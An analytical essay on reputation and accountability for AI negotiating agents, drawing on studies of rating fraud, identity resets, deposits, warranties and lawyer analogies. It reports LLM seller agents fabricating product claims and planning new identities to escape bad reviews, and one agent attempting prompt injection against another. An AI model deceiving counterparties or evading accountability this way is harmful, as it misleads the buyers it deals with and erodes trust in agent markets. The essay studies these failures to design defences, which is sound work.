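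Language models can reason in words that refusing to help now will make others less willing to help them later. An agent that learns only from rewards has to discover this connection, which is difficult because the reward arrives late and depends on others' opinions of it. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) call this the influence attribution problem in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. Their learning agent uses only public observations to model how others judge and act. It then calculates how a small change in its conduct would affect its reputation and, through that, its future rewards.

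In a donation game, the method reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Agents trained with four standard learning methods ended up acting the same way regardless of the other party's reputation. The agent learned among others that followed fixed rules for judging conduct, so the result doesn't show what happens when all agents learn at once. But it suggests that ordinary trial-and-error training may not teach a negotiating agent to use records.

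### Why the results differ

Whether an agent acts on a bad record depends partly on what it loses by doing so. In the donation game, refusing to help a greedy agent saves the donor 1, so the donor loses nothing by punishing. In TASMAN, rejecting a distrusted party's offer can mean losing a good deal. Buying and selling is more like TASMAN, because a buyer that refuses a price of 95 gives up its gain of 5.

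The models also differ in ways that their general ability doesn't fully predict. Gemini's scores of its counterparties were accurate, but it didn't act on them, while Grok used the same kind of score once it had advice. None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones may be better at detecting when their own vote is decisive.

Instructions probably explain much of ALIGN's success. Its prompts described the agents as far-sighted and warned them that every message would stay on a public log and might affect how others treated them later. In TASMAN, agents without advice got only a definition of the score. The consumers in the expert market had a list of their own past prices and payoffs and had to work out what these implied about each expert.

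That last difference comes partly from what the agents see. From a score alone, an agent can learn whom to distrust but not why. In ALIGN, the messages usually explained what the donor had done and why it mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which digit was good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. This is a reason for a negotiation record to show a buyer details such as "opened at 130, closed at 95, made no false claims" alongside the score.

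### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have language-model agents choose negotiating partners by their record of fair or aggressive deals. In TASMAN, agents actually bargain and there are scores based on earlier talks, but partners are fixed. In RepuNet, agents can leave their partners, but they don't haggle over terms. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), buyers choose among rated sellers, but the simulation sets the prices and tells buyers to use the ratings.

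A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Several sellers' agents would offer the same machine, each with a log of its earlier negotiations. One would usually have settled near 80 and another near 95. Buyers' agents would choose whom to approach and then bargain over the price. Some buyers would see the true logs, and others would see the same logs attached to the wrong sellers, the equivalent of TASMAN's random scores. The buyers' instructions shouldn't include a preference for fair sellers, because the test is meant to show whether buyers prefer them without being told to.

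Counting the buyers that approached each seller would show whether a seller's record affects whom buyers choose. Researchers would also have to add up each seller's profit over many sales to show whether fair dealing paid.

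## Whether a record disciplines its owner or is faked, spent and abandoned

Even if every buyer's agent read records correctly and acted on them, a seller could still either earn a good record by bargaining fairly and delivering what it promised, or look for a cheaper way to get one. A record disciplines a seller only if the seller would lose more than it gained by spoiling it.

### Four ways round a record

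A seller can build a good reputation on small deals and then use it to cheat on a large one. Suppose it makes ten sales of spare parts at 10 each and treats every buyer generously. Under the beta system its score is 11/12, or 0.92. It then takes an advance payment of 1,000 for a large machine and ships nothing, and its score drops only to 11/13, or 0.85. Weighting reports by value would lower the score much further after the theft, but the buyer would still have seen a high score beforehand, because every earlier report was good. A separate score for large sales would have been 0.5 before the theft, the same as a newcomer's.

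A seller with thirty complaints can also do an identity reset, leaving the complaints behind by closing its account and opening another the same afternoon. Some marketplaces require little from an agent that joins. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reported that OKX opened a marketplace on June 30 where people can deploy agents without registering a standard OKX profile, although the company planned anti-fraud checks.

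False ratings are a third possibility. The seller's principal might run five buyer agents that purchase machines and praise the seller. The money moves only between the principal's own accounts, so the fake sales cost only the transaction fees. Real buyers may also give top marks in return for, say, 2 off the price. A seller can use the same methods to generate complaints about a competitor.

When buyers and sellers rate each other, a seller can retaliate against honest raters. A buyer that reports a seller's false claim about a rival offer may get a bad rating in return, and it needs a good score for its next purchase. Its report would mostly help other buyers, so even a small risk of retaliation is a reason to keep quiet. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) studied this problem in *Engineering Trust*, using laboratory experiments based on feedback patterns from eBay and other sites. Changing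 how feedback reached the other side made reputations more accurate and trade more efficient. One change hid both ratings until neither side could react to the other's.

### What free names cost honest newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation can survive when anyone can freely return under a new name. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in randomly matched pairs, and everyone can see what each name has done before. Some players leave each round and others arrive, and players occasionally make mistakes.

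If players trusted a new name as much as an old one with a clean record, a cheat could return at once and lose nothing. Newcomers therefore have to get worse treatment than established players. In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players take advantage of them, and get good treatment only later. This gives established players something to protect. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium in their model supports substantially more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

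Suppose buyers pay established sellers 80 for the machine in advance. A dishonest seller can keep both the money and the machine, which earns it 60 more than delivering. If buyers treated new names the same way, it could cheat on every sale by changing its name each time. But if newcomers have to ship first and accept 65 for their first four sales, a new name costs any seller, honest or not, 4 × 15 = 60. A seller that cheats and starts again then gains nothing overall.

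The lower price at least passes value to the buyers. If buyers instead refused to deal with newcomers for a while, each lost sale would waste the whole surplus of 40.

Friedman and Resnick considered two remedies. The first is an entry fee, which lets buyers trust newcomers immediately but keeps out anyone who expects to earn little. A principal who would gain 20 from selling a single machine would not pay 60 to enter. The second is a free name that its holder can't replace. An authority would issue each person one name per market, using encryption so that it could not connect the name to the person. The proof of personhood discussed earlier could serve a similar purpose for AI agents.

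### Ratings on an open registry

AI agents already have a public system with open registration. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for recording agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It is meant for agents that have never dealt with each other, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It has three parts:

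- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each has a number, optional labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence such as proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw a rating but can't erase it, and anyone can attach a reply.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job.

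Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard leaves others to decide what a rating should measure, how to combine ratings and which reviewers to believe. A later version of the specification acknowledges that people can still use fake identities to inflate an agent's reputation. That version required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. This would have limited spam, but a dishonest agent could have withheld permission from clients likely to complain. The contracts now in use drop the requirement and block ratings only from the agent's owner and operators.

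An agent's identity under *ERC-8004* is a token that its owner can sell, so a good record can pass to a buyer who did not earn it. In a forum thread about the standard, a developer raised the further problem that the identity does not include the language model running the agent.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and found no working validation registry on any of them. An earlier snapshot, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), had 980 ratings from 197 addresses. Use on Ethereum had roughly tripled by the later study, but most ratings were on the other two chains.

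| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
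| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouped accounts with the same source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since one company might fund accounts for many honest users. Among agents that also had other ratings, the ratings flagged this way raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

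Faking is cheap partly because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average with almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 helps only a little. An agent with *n* ratings that average *m* then needs

*n*(90 − *m*) / (100 − 90)

perfect ratings to reach 90. With ten ratings averaging 80, it needs ten more, which would cost less than three cents on Base.

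The average can also be meaningless without any fraud, because reviewers use the same field for different things. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. A reviewer could use a label for fair bargaining, but the standard doesn't define a scale for it.

Little money depends on these scores so far. On Base, the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify had received $0.70, so the registry offers little evidence of how agents behave when they have a valuable reputation to lose. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, limiting each reviewer's influence and tying ratings to real transactions. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a network in which a group's influence depends on how much trust honest agents have extended to it, which the group can't increase by adding fake identities.

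### When a good name is worth more spent than kept

*Tempting the Agent* considers the harder case in which the reputation is real but the agent may decide to betray it. The model measures reputation by its level (how good the ratings are) and its maturity (how much recent evidence supports them). Both attract business, and each counts for more when the other is high. In the paper's numerical version, business is proportional to the square root of their product, so a perfect level with 1% of the maximum maturity attracts a tenth of the business it would at full maturity.

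In each period, the agent can stay honest and earn a fee on the business that clients entrust to it. Or it can steal part of that business, pay the cost of starting again and continue as a newcomer. The simplest version assumes that reputation changes so slowly that an honest agent's business stays constant, and so does a newcomer's. If the agent would be honest after a restart, honesty now pays when

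*fv*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *sv* − *k* + *d* × *fv*₀/(1 − *d*)

*v* is the agent's business per period, *f* the share it earns as a fee, *s* the share it could steal, *k* the cost of restarting, *v*₀ a newcomer's business per period, and *d* the value of the next period relative to this one. The left side is the value of all future fees under the current name. The right side is the stolen money minus the restart cost, plus the value of later fees under a new name.

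Scale the paper's baseline values so that the busiest agent handles 1,000 per period. An agent then earns a 6% fee on what it handles or can steal 70% of it, restarting costs 50, and a newcomer handles 10. With *d* at 0.9, an agent that handles 300 stays honest, because honesty is worth 18/0.1 = 180 and betrayal is worth 210 − 50 + 5.4, or about 165. An agent that handles 900 steals, because honesty is worth 540 and betrayal about 585. Stealing becomes the better choice once an agent handles more than about 446 per period.

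Each extra 100 of business adds 60 to the value of honesty here but 70 to the value of betrayal, so a larger reputation increases what the agent can steal by more than it increases what the agent would lose. If *d* is 0.95, another 100 of business adds 120 to the value of honesty and still adds 70 to the value of betrayal. For the agent that handles 900, honesty is then worth 1,080 and betrayal about 591. In general, a larger reputation strengthens discipline if *f*/(1 − *d*) is greater than *s*, and temptation if it is smaller.

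If an agent's operator plans to close the business next month, *d* falls sharply, and agents with long, excellent records then have the most to gain from a final theft. The calculation also somewhat overstates the appeal of honesty, because it ignores the cost of good service and assumes that a newcomer never rebuilds its business. In the paper's full numerical solutions, the simple rule works well when reputation changes slowly but fails in some cases when scores react quickly.

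A cheat may do better by keeping its old name if the marketplace lowers its score only a little, because it can keep much of its business. Betrayal is then more profitable than if the agent had to start from nothing. In the numerical solutions, forcing a restart generally left fewer situations in which betrayal was worthwhile. A mild penalty for a proven theft can therefore do more harm than letting agents change names freely.

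The model also predicts that honest agents will put in less effort as their ratings rise, because further improvement brings in less extra business. It predicts that they will put in more effort as their records grow longer, because a better score is worth more when a long record supports it.

### Deposits that an agent can lose

A marketplace can make betrayal more expensive by requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Suppose the agent that handles 900 has to deposit 8% of that, or 72, and tying up money costs it 3% per period. Losing the deposit reduces the value of betrayal from 585 to about 513. Keeping the money tied up costs the agent about 2.2 per period, which reduces the value of honesty from 540 to 518, still slightly more than the value of betrayal.

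The deposit costs this agent 4% of its fee income even if it never cheats. *Tempting the Agent* shows that a larger deposit also makes an honest agent work less hard, because each unit of business is worth less to it. If tying up money cost more than the agent earned in fees, honest work would lose money. The paper therefore favours the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and suggests paying the agent a return on it. Even then, principals with little cash may struggle to raise the deposit.

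*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests a similar idea with language models. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by the older model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost 4 to make and sold for 8, while a poor one cost 2 and sold for 3. A seller earned 6 by passing off a poor product as good and 4 by selling a good one. Buyers learned the quality after buying and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

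In some markets, sellers could also attach a warranty, which put 8 at stake for a product advertised as good. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and would receive the 8 if it was false. An unchallenged lie earned the seller 6, so a seller caught lying under warranty lost 2 overall. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, lying under warranty earns 6 − 8*p* on average, which is less than the 4 earned by selling honestly when *p* is above a quarter.

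| Average per run of ten rounds | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Warranties cut the share of misdescribed products from about 13% to 3%, and both sides gained. Each figure is an average of only five runs. Warranties made little difference when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices, with misdescribed sales averaging 9.8 without warranties and 8.0 with them. They nearly eliminated such sales when the messages were about higher platform fees or urgent debts.

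The researchers also interviewed the sellers in the ratings-only markets. Every seller said it would switch to poor products if the current round were the last. In 63% of interviews, sellers chose to take a new identity to escape bad reviews, and in 23% they chose to cut prices to build a reputation quickly. These rates probably overstate what sellers would have planned unprompted, because each question offered only two answers and the one about identities told every seller that it had many bad reviews from past fraud. During the market runs, sellers restarted under new identities in about 11 of every 100 decisions, but their instructions listed this as an option.

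The experiment is a poor test of whether ratings discipline sellers, because buyers had so much money that every listed product sold, whatever the seller's rating. Lying was always the most profitable choice in the ratings-only markets, yet sellers were honest in most sales. The evidence for warranties is stronger, because a successful challenge cost the seller money.

### Penalties based on complaints

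Warranties require someone to check the product. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for marketplaces where the only evidence is complaints, some of them mistaken. Their sellers were language models that wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues and could invent features such as "fully waterproof". Even when told to be honest, competing sellers fabricated at rates of 63% to 80%.

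After each round, the marketplace lowers a seller's reputation by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

where *D* is the complaint rate, τ the rate that the marketplace forgives as noise, *r* the seller's reputation between 0 and 1, and *c* the overall severity. The setting λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each complaint about it indicates more undetected lying.

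In the experiments, the complaint limit τ was about 7.5% and λ was about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 5% of buyers would lose nothing. A seller with complaints from 20% would be 12.5 points over the limit. The formula would multiply this excess by 4.6 if the seller had a perfect reputation and by 2.8 if its reputation were 0.5.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the beta system and 89% under a version of the rule that forgave no complaints. The penalty protected buyers partly by sending less business to low-rated liars. A liar that calculated perfectly could keep its complaints at 7.5% and escape the penalty, but it could then mislead only about 2.3% of buyers. Language models told to try this lied too much and lost their reputations.

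The penalty by itself hardly changed how much the sellers fabricated. They fabricated less only when Yang and colleagues added a short note after a seller's score fell, prompting it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A general note given at the same moments had almost no effect. Explaining in advance that lies would lower ratings and sales was not enough either. The models then wrote about correcting themselves, but their fabrication rates stayed near 50%.

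The economic models assume that an agent works out the consequences of its conduct. These sellers mostly failed to connect their lost reputation with their own lies until a note drew their attention to it. An operator that profits from its agent's lies has little reason to add such a note, but a marketplace could send one whenever it lowers a score.

### From honest delivery to fair bargaining

All these results concern stealing, poor quality or false claims about products. None of the sellers haggled over price, so the results apply only partly to fair bargaining.

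The argument about free names also applies to overcharging, but the gain per sale is smaller. A seller that charges 95 instead of 80 gains 15 per sale, compared with 60 for keeping both the payment and the machine. If a new name costs 60, a seller exposed after its first overpriced sale would lose money by restarting. But if buyers need ten sales to recognise the overcharging, the seller gains 150 before it has to pay 60 for a new name.

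The temptation in *Tempting the Agent* applies less well to bargaining, because an agent trusted with 900 can take most of it at once, while a hard bargainer still needs the buyer to accept its price. A seller with an excellent reputation is more likely to exploit it gradually, by raising prices for buyers who no longer look elsewhere.

A deposit works only if someone can prove a breach, and a seller who charges 95 breaks no promise. A deposit could back a promise the seller chose to make, such as never charging more than 84, because an invoice would show whether the seller had kept it. It could also cover lies told during the talks, but buyers rarely find out that a rival offer was invented, so they would seldom make a claim.

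Complaint-based penalties may work less well for unfair prices than for faulty products. Yang and colleagues assume that satisfied buyers seldom complain, which is reasonable when the complaint would be that a jacket isn't waterproof. But nearly every buyer would have liked a lower price, and a buyer that hopes to deal with the seller again may complain to get one. If fair sellers attract almost as many complaints as greedy ones, the marketplace can't choose a complaint rate to tolerate that separates the two groups.

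False ratings are at least as serious a problem for bargaining. Proof of payment shows that money moved, but not whether the same principal controlled both accounts. A seller could build a record of generous prices by selling ten machines to its own buyers' agents at 70. With a marketplace fee of 5%, these sales would cost it 35, and it would more than recover that by charging three real buyers 95 instead of 80.

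## Whose reputation it is: the model's, the company's or the client's

Xiong and colleagues recommend capping each principal's influence on a score, rather than each account's, to stop sellers from praising themselves through several accounts. A similar problem arises with the agent that receives the ratings, because its conduct depends on several parties.

One language model may bargain for millions of clients. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, the same model represented people who wanted different things. If an agent running on that model treats a buyer badly, the complaint could go on the record of the model, its developer, the deployed agent or the client.

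### One ruthless order

Suppose a retiring workshop owner has one machine to sell. The owner hires an agent from a broker that sells machines for many clients and normally settles near 80, but orders the agent to be ruthless. The agent opens at 130, invents a rival offer and closes at 95. The buyer discovers the lie and complains.

| Record attached to | What it predicts | Who pays for the ruthless sale | Who can escape it |
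|---|---|---|---|
| Model | General habits, such as how readily it lies | Everyone who uses the model, each very slightly | Principals, by choosing another model |
| Developer | Which orders the company's models refuse | All the company's customers | Principals, by choosing another company |
| Deployed agent | Conduct under the broker's usual instructions | The broker and its later clients | The owner, by leaving, and the broker, by renaming the agent |
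| Principal | What the owner will order next time | The owner | An owner who opens a new account or never sells again |

If the agent already had 90 good reports and 10 bad ones, the complaint lowers its beta score from 0.892 to 0.883. The model may have a million reports, so one more makes no visible difference. The owner's score would fall from a newcomer's 0.50 to 0.33, but the owner has no more machines to sell. The broker's later clients lose a little business because of an order they didn't give.

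### How much each record predicts

A model's record has some value to a buyer, because *PieArena* showed that models differ in how much they deceive, how closely they follow instructions and how counterparties regard them. But the more obedient a model is, the more its conduct depends on whoever it negotiates for. Suppose 1,000 sellers use the same model, and 950 of them settle at 80 while the other 50 order it to get 95. The average price is 80.75, which gives a buyer almost no warning of the one seller in twenty that will demand 95.

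The evidence on how much such orders matter is mixed. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that ruthless agents in Project Swap scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. But in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, results varied with the warmth and dominance in each agent's prompt. Both findings concern agents' results, and two agents can get similar results while treating their counterparties very differently.

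A principal's record should carry over to some extent when the principal changes agents. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra) found that principals' gender and personality explained a substantial part of their agents' results, even though the agents had no access to this information. Principals also differed in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what they want. A principal's score would therefore partly measure skill at writing instructions, and it could penalise people for patterns associated with their gender.

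The deployed agent's record is probably the best guide as long as its model and standing instructions stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers signal material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, so that the agent has to prove its credentials again. It also recommends non-transferable credentials that expire. Under these rules, a buyer would at least know when an old record no longer described the agent.

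A developer's record is least useful for predicting price, because the company serves both fair and ruthless clients. It is more useful for predicting lies, because the company can train its models to refuse some orders. If the model had refused to invent a rival offer, the owner could still have held out for 95 without lying.

### Who takes the blame

A sale made by an AI agent legally binds the agent's owner. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that software can't be liable or enter agreements itself because it isn't a legal entity. It can still form contracts for its user under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American law on electronic contracts.

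*The AI Double Standard* (2024) found in an experiment with 720 people that an immoral act by one chatbot made people think worse of chatbots in general. An immoral act by one human assistant also made people think worse of human assistants, but the paper concludes from its two experiments that people judge AIs more harshly than humans when one of them misbehaves. The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how much business honest agents would lose when another agent misbehaves.

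Blaming the principal works only if an identity reset can't erase the blame, and *Tempting the Agent* notes that resets may be easier when the agent has no verified link to a lasting person or company. Even with a verified link, a bad score can't deter an owner making a last sale. The broker, who will keep making deals, has more to lose, which is why lawyers are a useful precedent.

### How a lawyer's reputation can help two distrustful clients

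In *Disputing Through Agents*, a 1994 law review article, Gilson and Mnookin argue that clients who don't trust each other can cooperate by hiring lawyers who would damage their own reputations if they failed to cooperate. They imagine two people disputing $100 before a judge. Each can disclose all the relevant information or hide the unfavourable part.

If both sides disclose their information, each gets $50. If both hide it, each spends $15 to force out some of what the other is hiding and ends up with $35. If only one hides it, that side gets $70, while the other gets $30 from the judge but spends $15, leaving $15. Each side therefore does better by hiding, getting $70 instead of $50 if the other discloses and $35 instead of $15 if the other hides. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two rational people end up with $35 each when they could have had $50.

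The argument that lawyers can solve this problem has six premises:

1. The clients can't make a binding promise to cooperate. They could sign a contract to "conduct a lawsuit cooperatively", but a judge would rarely be able to tell whether someone had broken it.
2. Some lawyers have reputations for cooperating, and clients can find out who they are.
3. Both clients reveal their choice of lawyer before the case begins. A client who chose a cooperative lawyer and finds that the other side has hired a fighter, or "gladiator", can switch without cost.
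4. Once the case is under way, neither client can change lawyers.
5. If a supposedly cooperative lawyer starts hiding things, the lawyer on the other side notices and tells colleagues.
6. The lawyer would lose more by damaging that reputation than a client would pay for the betrayal.

A client can then safely choose a cooperative lawyer. If the other client does the same, each gets $50. If the other client hires a gladiator, the first client switches to one too and gets $35, the same as if they had started with a gladiator. Neither client has a reason to start with a gladiator, because neither can get $70 by exploiting the other.

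A lawyer's reputation has to be worth more to the lawyer than a client would pay the lawyer to betray a cooperative opponent. Betrayal raises the client's payoff from $50 to $70, so the client would pay at most $20 for it. Gilson and Mnookin expect clients to pay cooperative lawyers a premium out of the $15 they gain when both sides avoid hiding information. If the premium is $5 a case, a lawyer who expects more than four further cases would lose more by betraying than the client can offer, ignoring any discount for later income.

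Lawyers can stop trusting another lawyer on the word of a colleague who saw the misconduct, even if it couldn't be proved in court. This is an advantage of reputation over contracts, though it also leaves room for false accusations.

### A test with law students

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested part of this argument at Harvard Law School. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The cooperator always cooperated, the gladiator never did, and a third agent followed any mixture the student set in advance. Over the ten rounds, clients earned $5 each if both agents were cooperators and $3 each if both were gladiators. If a gladiator faced a cooperator, the gladiator's client earned $7 and the other client earned $1.

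In the plain game, 7 of 40 students (17.5%) chose the cooperative agent. In the other version, students who had chosen it could switch if their opponent had not, and 35 of 46 (76.1%) chose it. Nine of them faced an uncooperative agent, and all nine switched, six to the gladiator and three to a mixture.

Because of those switches, there was less cooperation than one would expect from the 76.1%. Afterward, 26 students still had the cooperative agent, so both sides cooperated throughout in 13 of 23 pairs. Croson and Mnookin also report that 80.4% of moves were cooperative, but that figure fits the other numbers only if it counts students' original choices. After the switches, it was about 64%, still well above the 39% in the plain game.

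The "lawyers" were fixed programs, so the experiment is arguably a better model of software agents than of lawyers. It shows what clients do when they know for certain how each agent will behave, but not whether an agent can earn a reputation for behaving that way, or would keep doing so if a client offered it money to stop.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI agents

Gilson and Mnookin note that a negotiation has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma only if the two sides together gain more when both cooperate than when both defect. This was true of the earlier contract over delivery and warranty, where sharing information raised the total gain, but it isn't true of haggling over price alone. A cooperative agent can make it safe for two principals to share information, but the argument gives the workshop owner no reason to accept 80 instead of 95.

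Croson and Mnookin call the remaining assumptions demanding. Reputations must be known in advance and stable, switching must be free beforehand, and nobody may switch afterwards.

A lawyer's name is disclosed on the first court filing. A marketplace could similarly require agents to show their model and operator. But a buyer would learn little from these names if the owner's order to be ruthless stayed private. The buyer would also have to see the order or know that the broker's agent refuses such orders.

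Somebody also has to identify the other side's agent correctly. Gilson and Mnookin credit the economist Thomas Schelling with pointing out that a cooperative lawyer has a reason not to warn a client that the opponent has hired a gladiator, because the lawyer will then lose the job. A company that supplies cooperative agents would have the same reason to tell its customers that the other side's agent is fair.

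An AI agent's reputation is less stable than a lawyer's, because an operator can change the agent's conduct overnight. A principal can also switch AI agents more easily before a negotiation, because replacing one takes seconds.

The ban on switching afterwards is the hardest to reproduce with AI agents. A client who fires a lawyer in the middle of a case has to pay another to learn the facts. A new AI agent can read the whole file almost instantly, and the owner can also keep the same agent and change its instructions. The owner could start with cooperative instructions, learn how badly the buyer needs fast delivery, and then order the agent to demand a rush fee.

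In the $100 dispute, a principal can gain $20 by switching its agent to aggressive bargaining once the opponent has disclosed everything. A marketplace could prevent this by freezing each agent's instructions until the talks end, or deter it by taking a deposit of more than $20 that the principal loses by changing them. Some changes would have to be allowed, since a real rival offer can arrive halfway through.

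### Why a large firm can refuse a client

A lawyer with few clients may not be able to keep a good reputation. If one client provides much of the lawyer's income, a threat to leave may be enough to make the lawyer use unfair tactics. Gilson and Mnookin cite an audit firm that got more than 40% of its revenue from the insurer Equity Funding and missed a massive fraud there. Peat Marwick, a much bigger firm, got only 0.5% of its revenue from its largest audit client.

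Large firms also outlast their members, so a lawyer on a last case before retirement still has reason to protect the firm's reputation. In the machine example, a broker with hundreds of clients can refuse the order to negotiate ruthlessly more easily than a broker with two. A developer has even more clients and outlasts any version of its model, which is a reason to attach part of the record to the developer.

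However, if a firm pays its lawyers according to the revenue they bring in, a client who matters little to the firm can matter a lot to the lawyer on the case. That lawyer gets most of the gain from risking the firm's reputation but bears only part of the loss. A small broker that runs its agent on a respected company's model has a similar incentive to risk that company's reputation.

Gilson and Mnookin accept that opposing lawyers could also work together against their clients by dragging out a case to earn higher fees, and that neither would then report the other. Similarly, if the agents on both sides run on the same developer's model, a buyer's own agent might not report the other's misconduct.

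### Loyalty to the client

An agent that refuses to be ruthless may be protecting its operator's reputation while harming its principal's interests. Under American professional standards, lawyers are expected to assert a client's position zealously. When opponents complained about the conduct of the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell, its chairman reportedly replied that "clients like a law firm that's aggressive".

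In the example, refusing the order could cost the owner 15. Whether that is disloyal depends largely on what the owner knew. If the broker explains beforehand that its agent won't lie or make threats, the owner can hire a different agent. In Gilson and Mnookin's account, clients choose cooperative lawyers because those lawyers won't turn on the other side later. But if the agent quietly settles for 80 while the owner thinks it is fighting for 95, it has betrayed the owner, however fair the buyer considers the deal.

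Pressure to appear loyal can also make lawyers more aggressive. In *When Friends Become Foes*, Uribe, Sytch and Kim (2019) studied 21,757 lawyers in 4,913 lawsuits over patents, trademarks and copyrights. When the clients had never sued each other, the estimated chance of a trial was 19% if none of the opposing lawyers had worked together and about 5% if nearly all had. When the clients had a history of suing each other, having lawyers who had worked together raised the chance to about 27%, and such cases lasted about 30 months longer.

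When a fifth of the opposing lawyers had worked together, the chance of a trial was 14% for clients without a history of lawsuits and 18% for old enemies. Old enemies also lost more than $120 million in market value on average when their lawyers had worked with the other side's. These lawyers were less willing to agree on routine matters such as extending a deadline, and Uribe and colleagues think they were trying to prove their loyalty. The evidence is observational, and the most extreme estimates rest on the only 34 cases where all the opposing lawyers had worked together.

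AI agents may not feel this pressure, but their operators could. If an owner sees that the broker's agent has made forty friendly deals with the buyer's agent, the owner may suspect that the broker's agent will go easy on a regular partner. The broker could respond by making its agent tougher with the counterparties that trust it most.

### When hiring an agent is itself the dilemma

The economists Ashenfelter and Bloom, later joined by Dahl, argue that hiring lawyers can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. As Gilson and Mnookin summarise the argument, each side hires a lawyer to avoid being the only one without, although both would do better if neither did. The evidence comes from pay arbitration for New Jersey police and other public safety workers, in which each side could represent itself. A separate study of employee grievances found that awards were no different when both sides had lawyers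 than when neither did.

Gilson and Mnookin reply that their argument covers disputes in which the parties must use lawyers. In the New Jersey cases, employers represented themselves more than two-thirds of the time and unions more than a third. They add that early disclosure could solve this dilemma too, because a side that planned to do without a lawyer could hire one if the other side hired one.

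With AI agents, the equivalent choice may be whether to pay for a stronger model. In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices for both sellers and buyers. If both sides upgrade, these gains roughly cancel out, but both have still paid. A record of fair dealing wouldn't prevent this, since neither side has done anything unfair. According to Colliander, Vaccaro told the *Financial Times* that powerful models could help people who could never afford a representative, but that gaps in bargaining power may grow if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

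### Anthropic's talks with law firms

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, the question is how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. The work covers haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and salary negotiations. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details come from unnamed people.

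Colliander relays one idea, which is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Some suspicion is reasonable, because one agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition tried to trick another into revealing private information through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message the other agent reads.

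In their report on Project Swap, Anthropic's researchers note that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Both existing rules protect the client, but neither would have protected the buyer from the invented offer.

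A signed mandate could protect the buyer by showing who should be held responsible for a complaint. If the owner ordered the agent to be ruthless, the marketplace could put the complaint on the owner's record and a smaller mark on the broker's for accepting the order. If the owner asked for honest bargaining and the agent lied anyway, the complaint should go on the agent's record and perhaps the developer's. The mandate could stay sealed until someone complained, because it might contain the lowest price the owner would take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly calls for agents to carry proof of who authorised them and what they may do.

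The retired owner can ignore all of this because the complaint arrives after the last sale. The broker and the developer will still want customers next year, so they need to share responsibility for the orders their agents accept.
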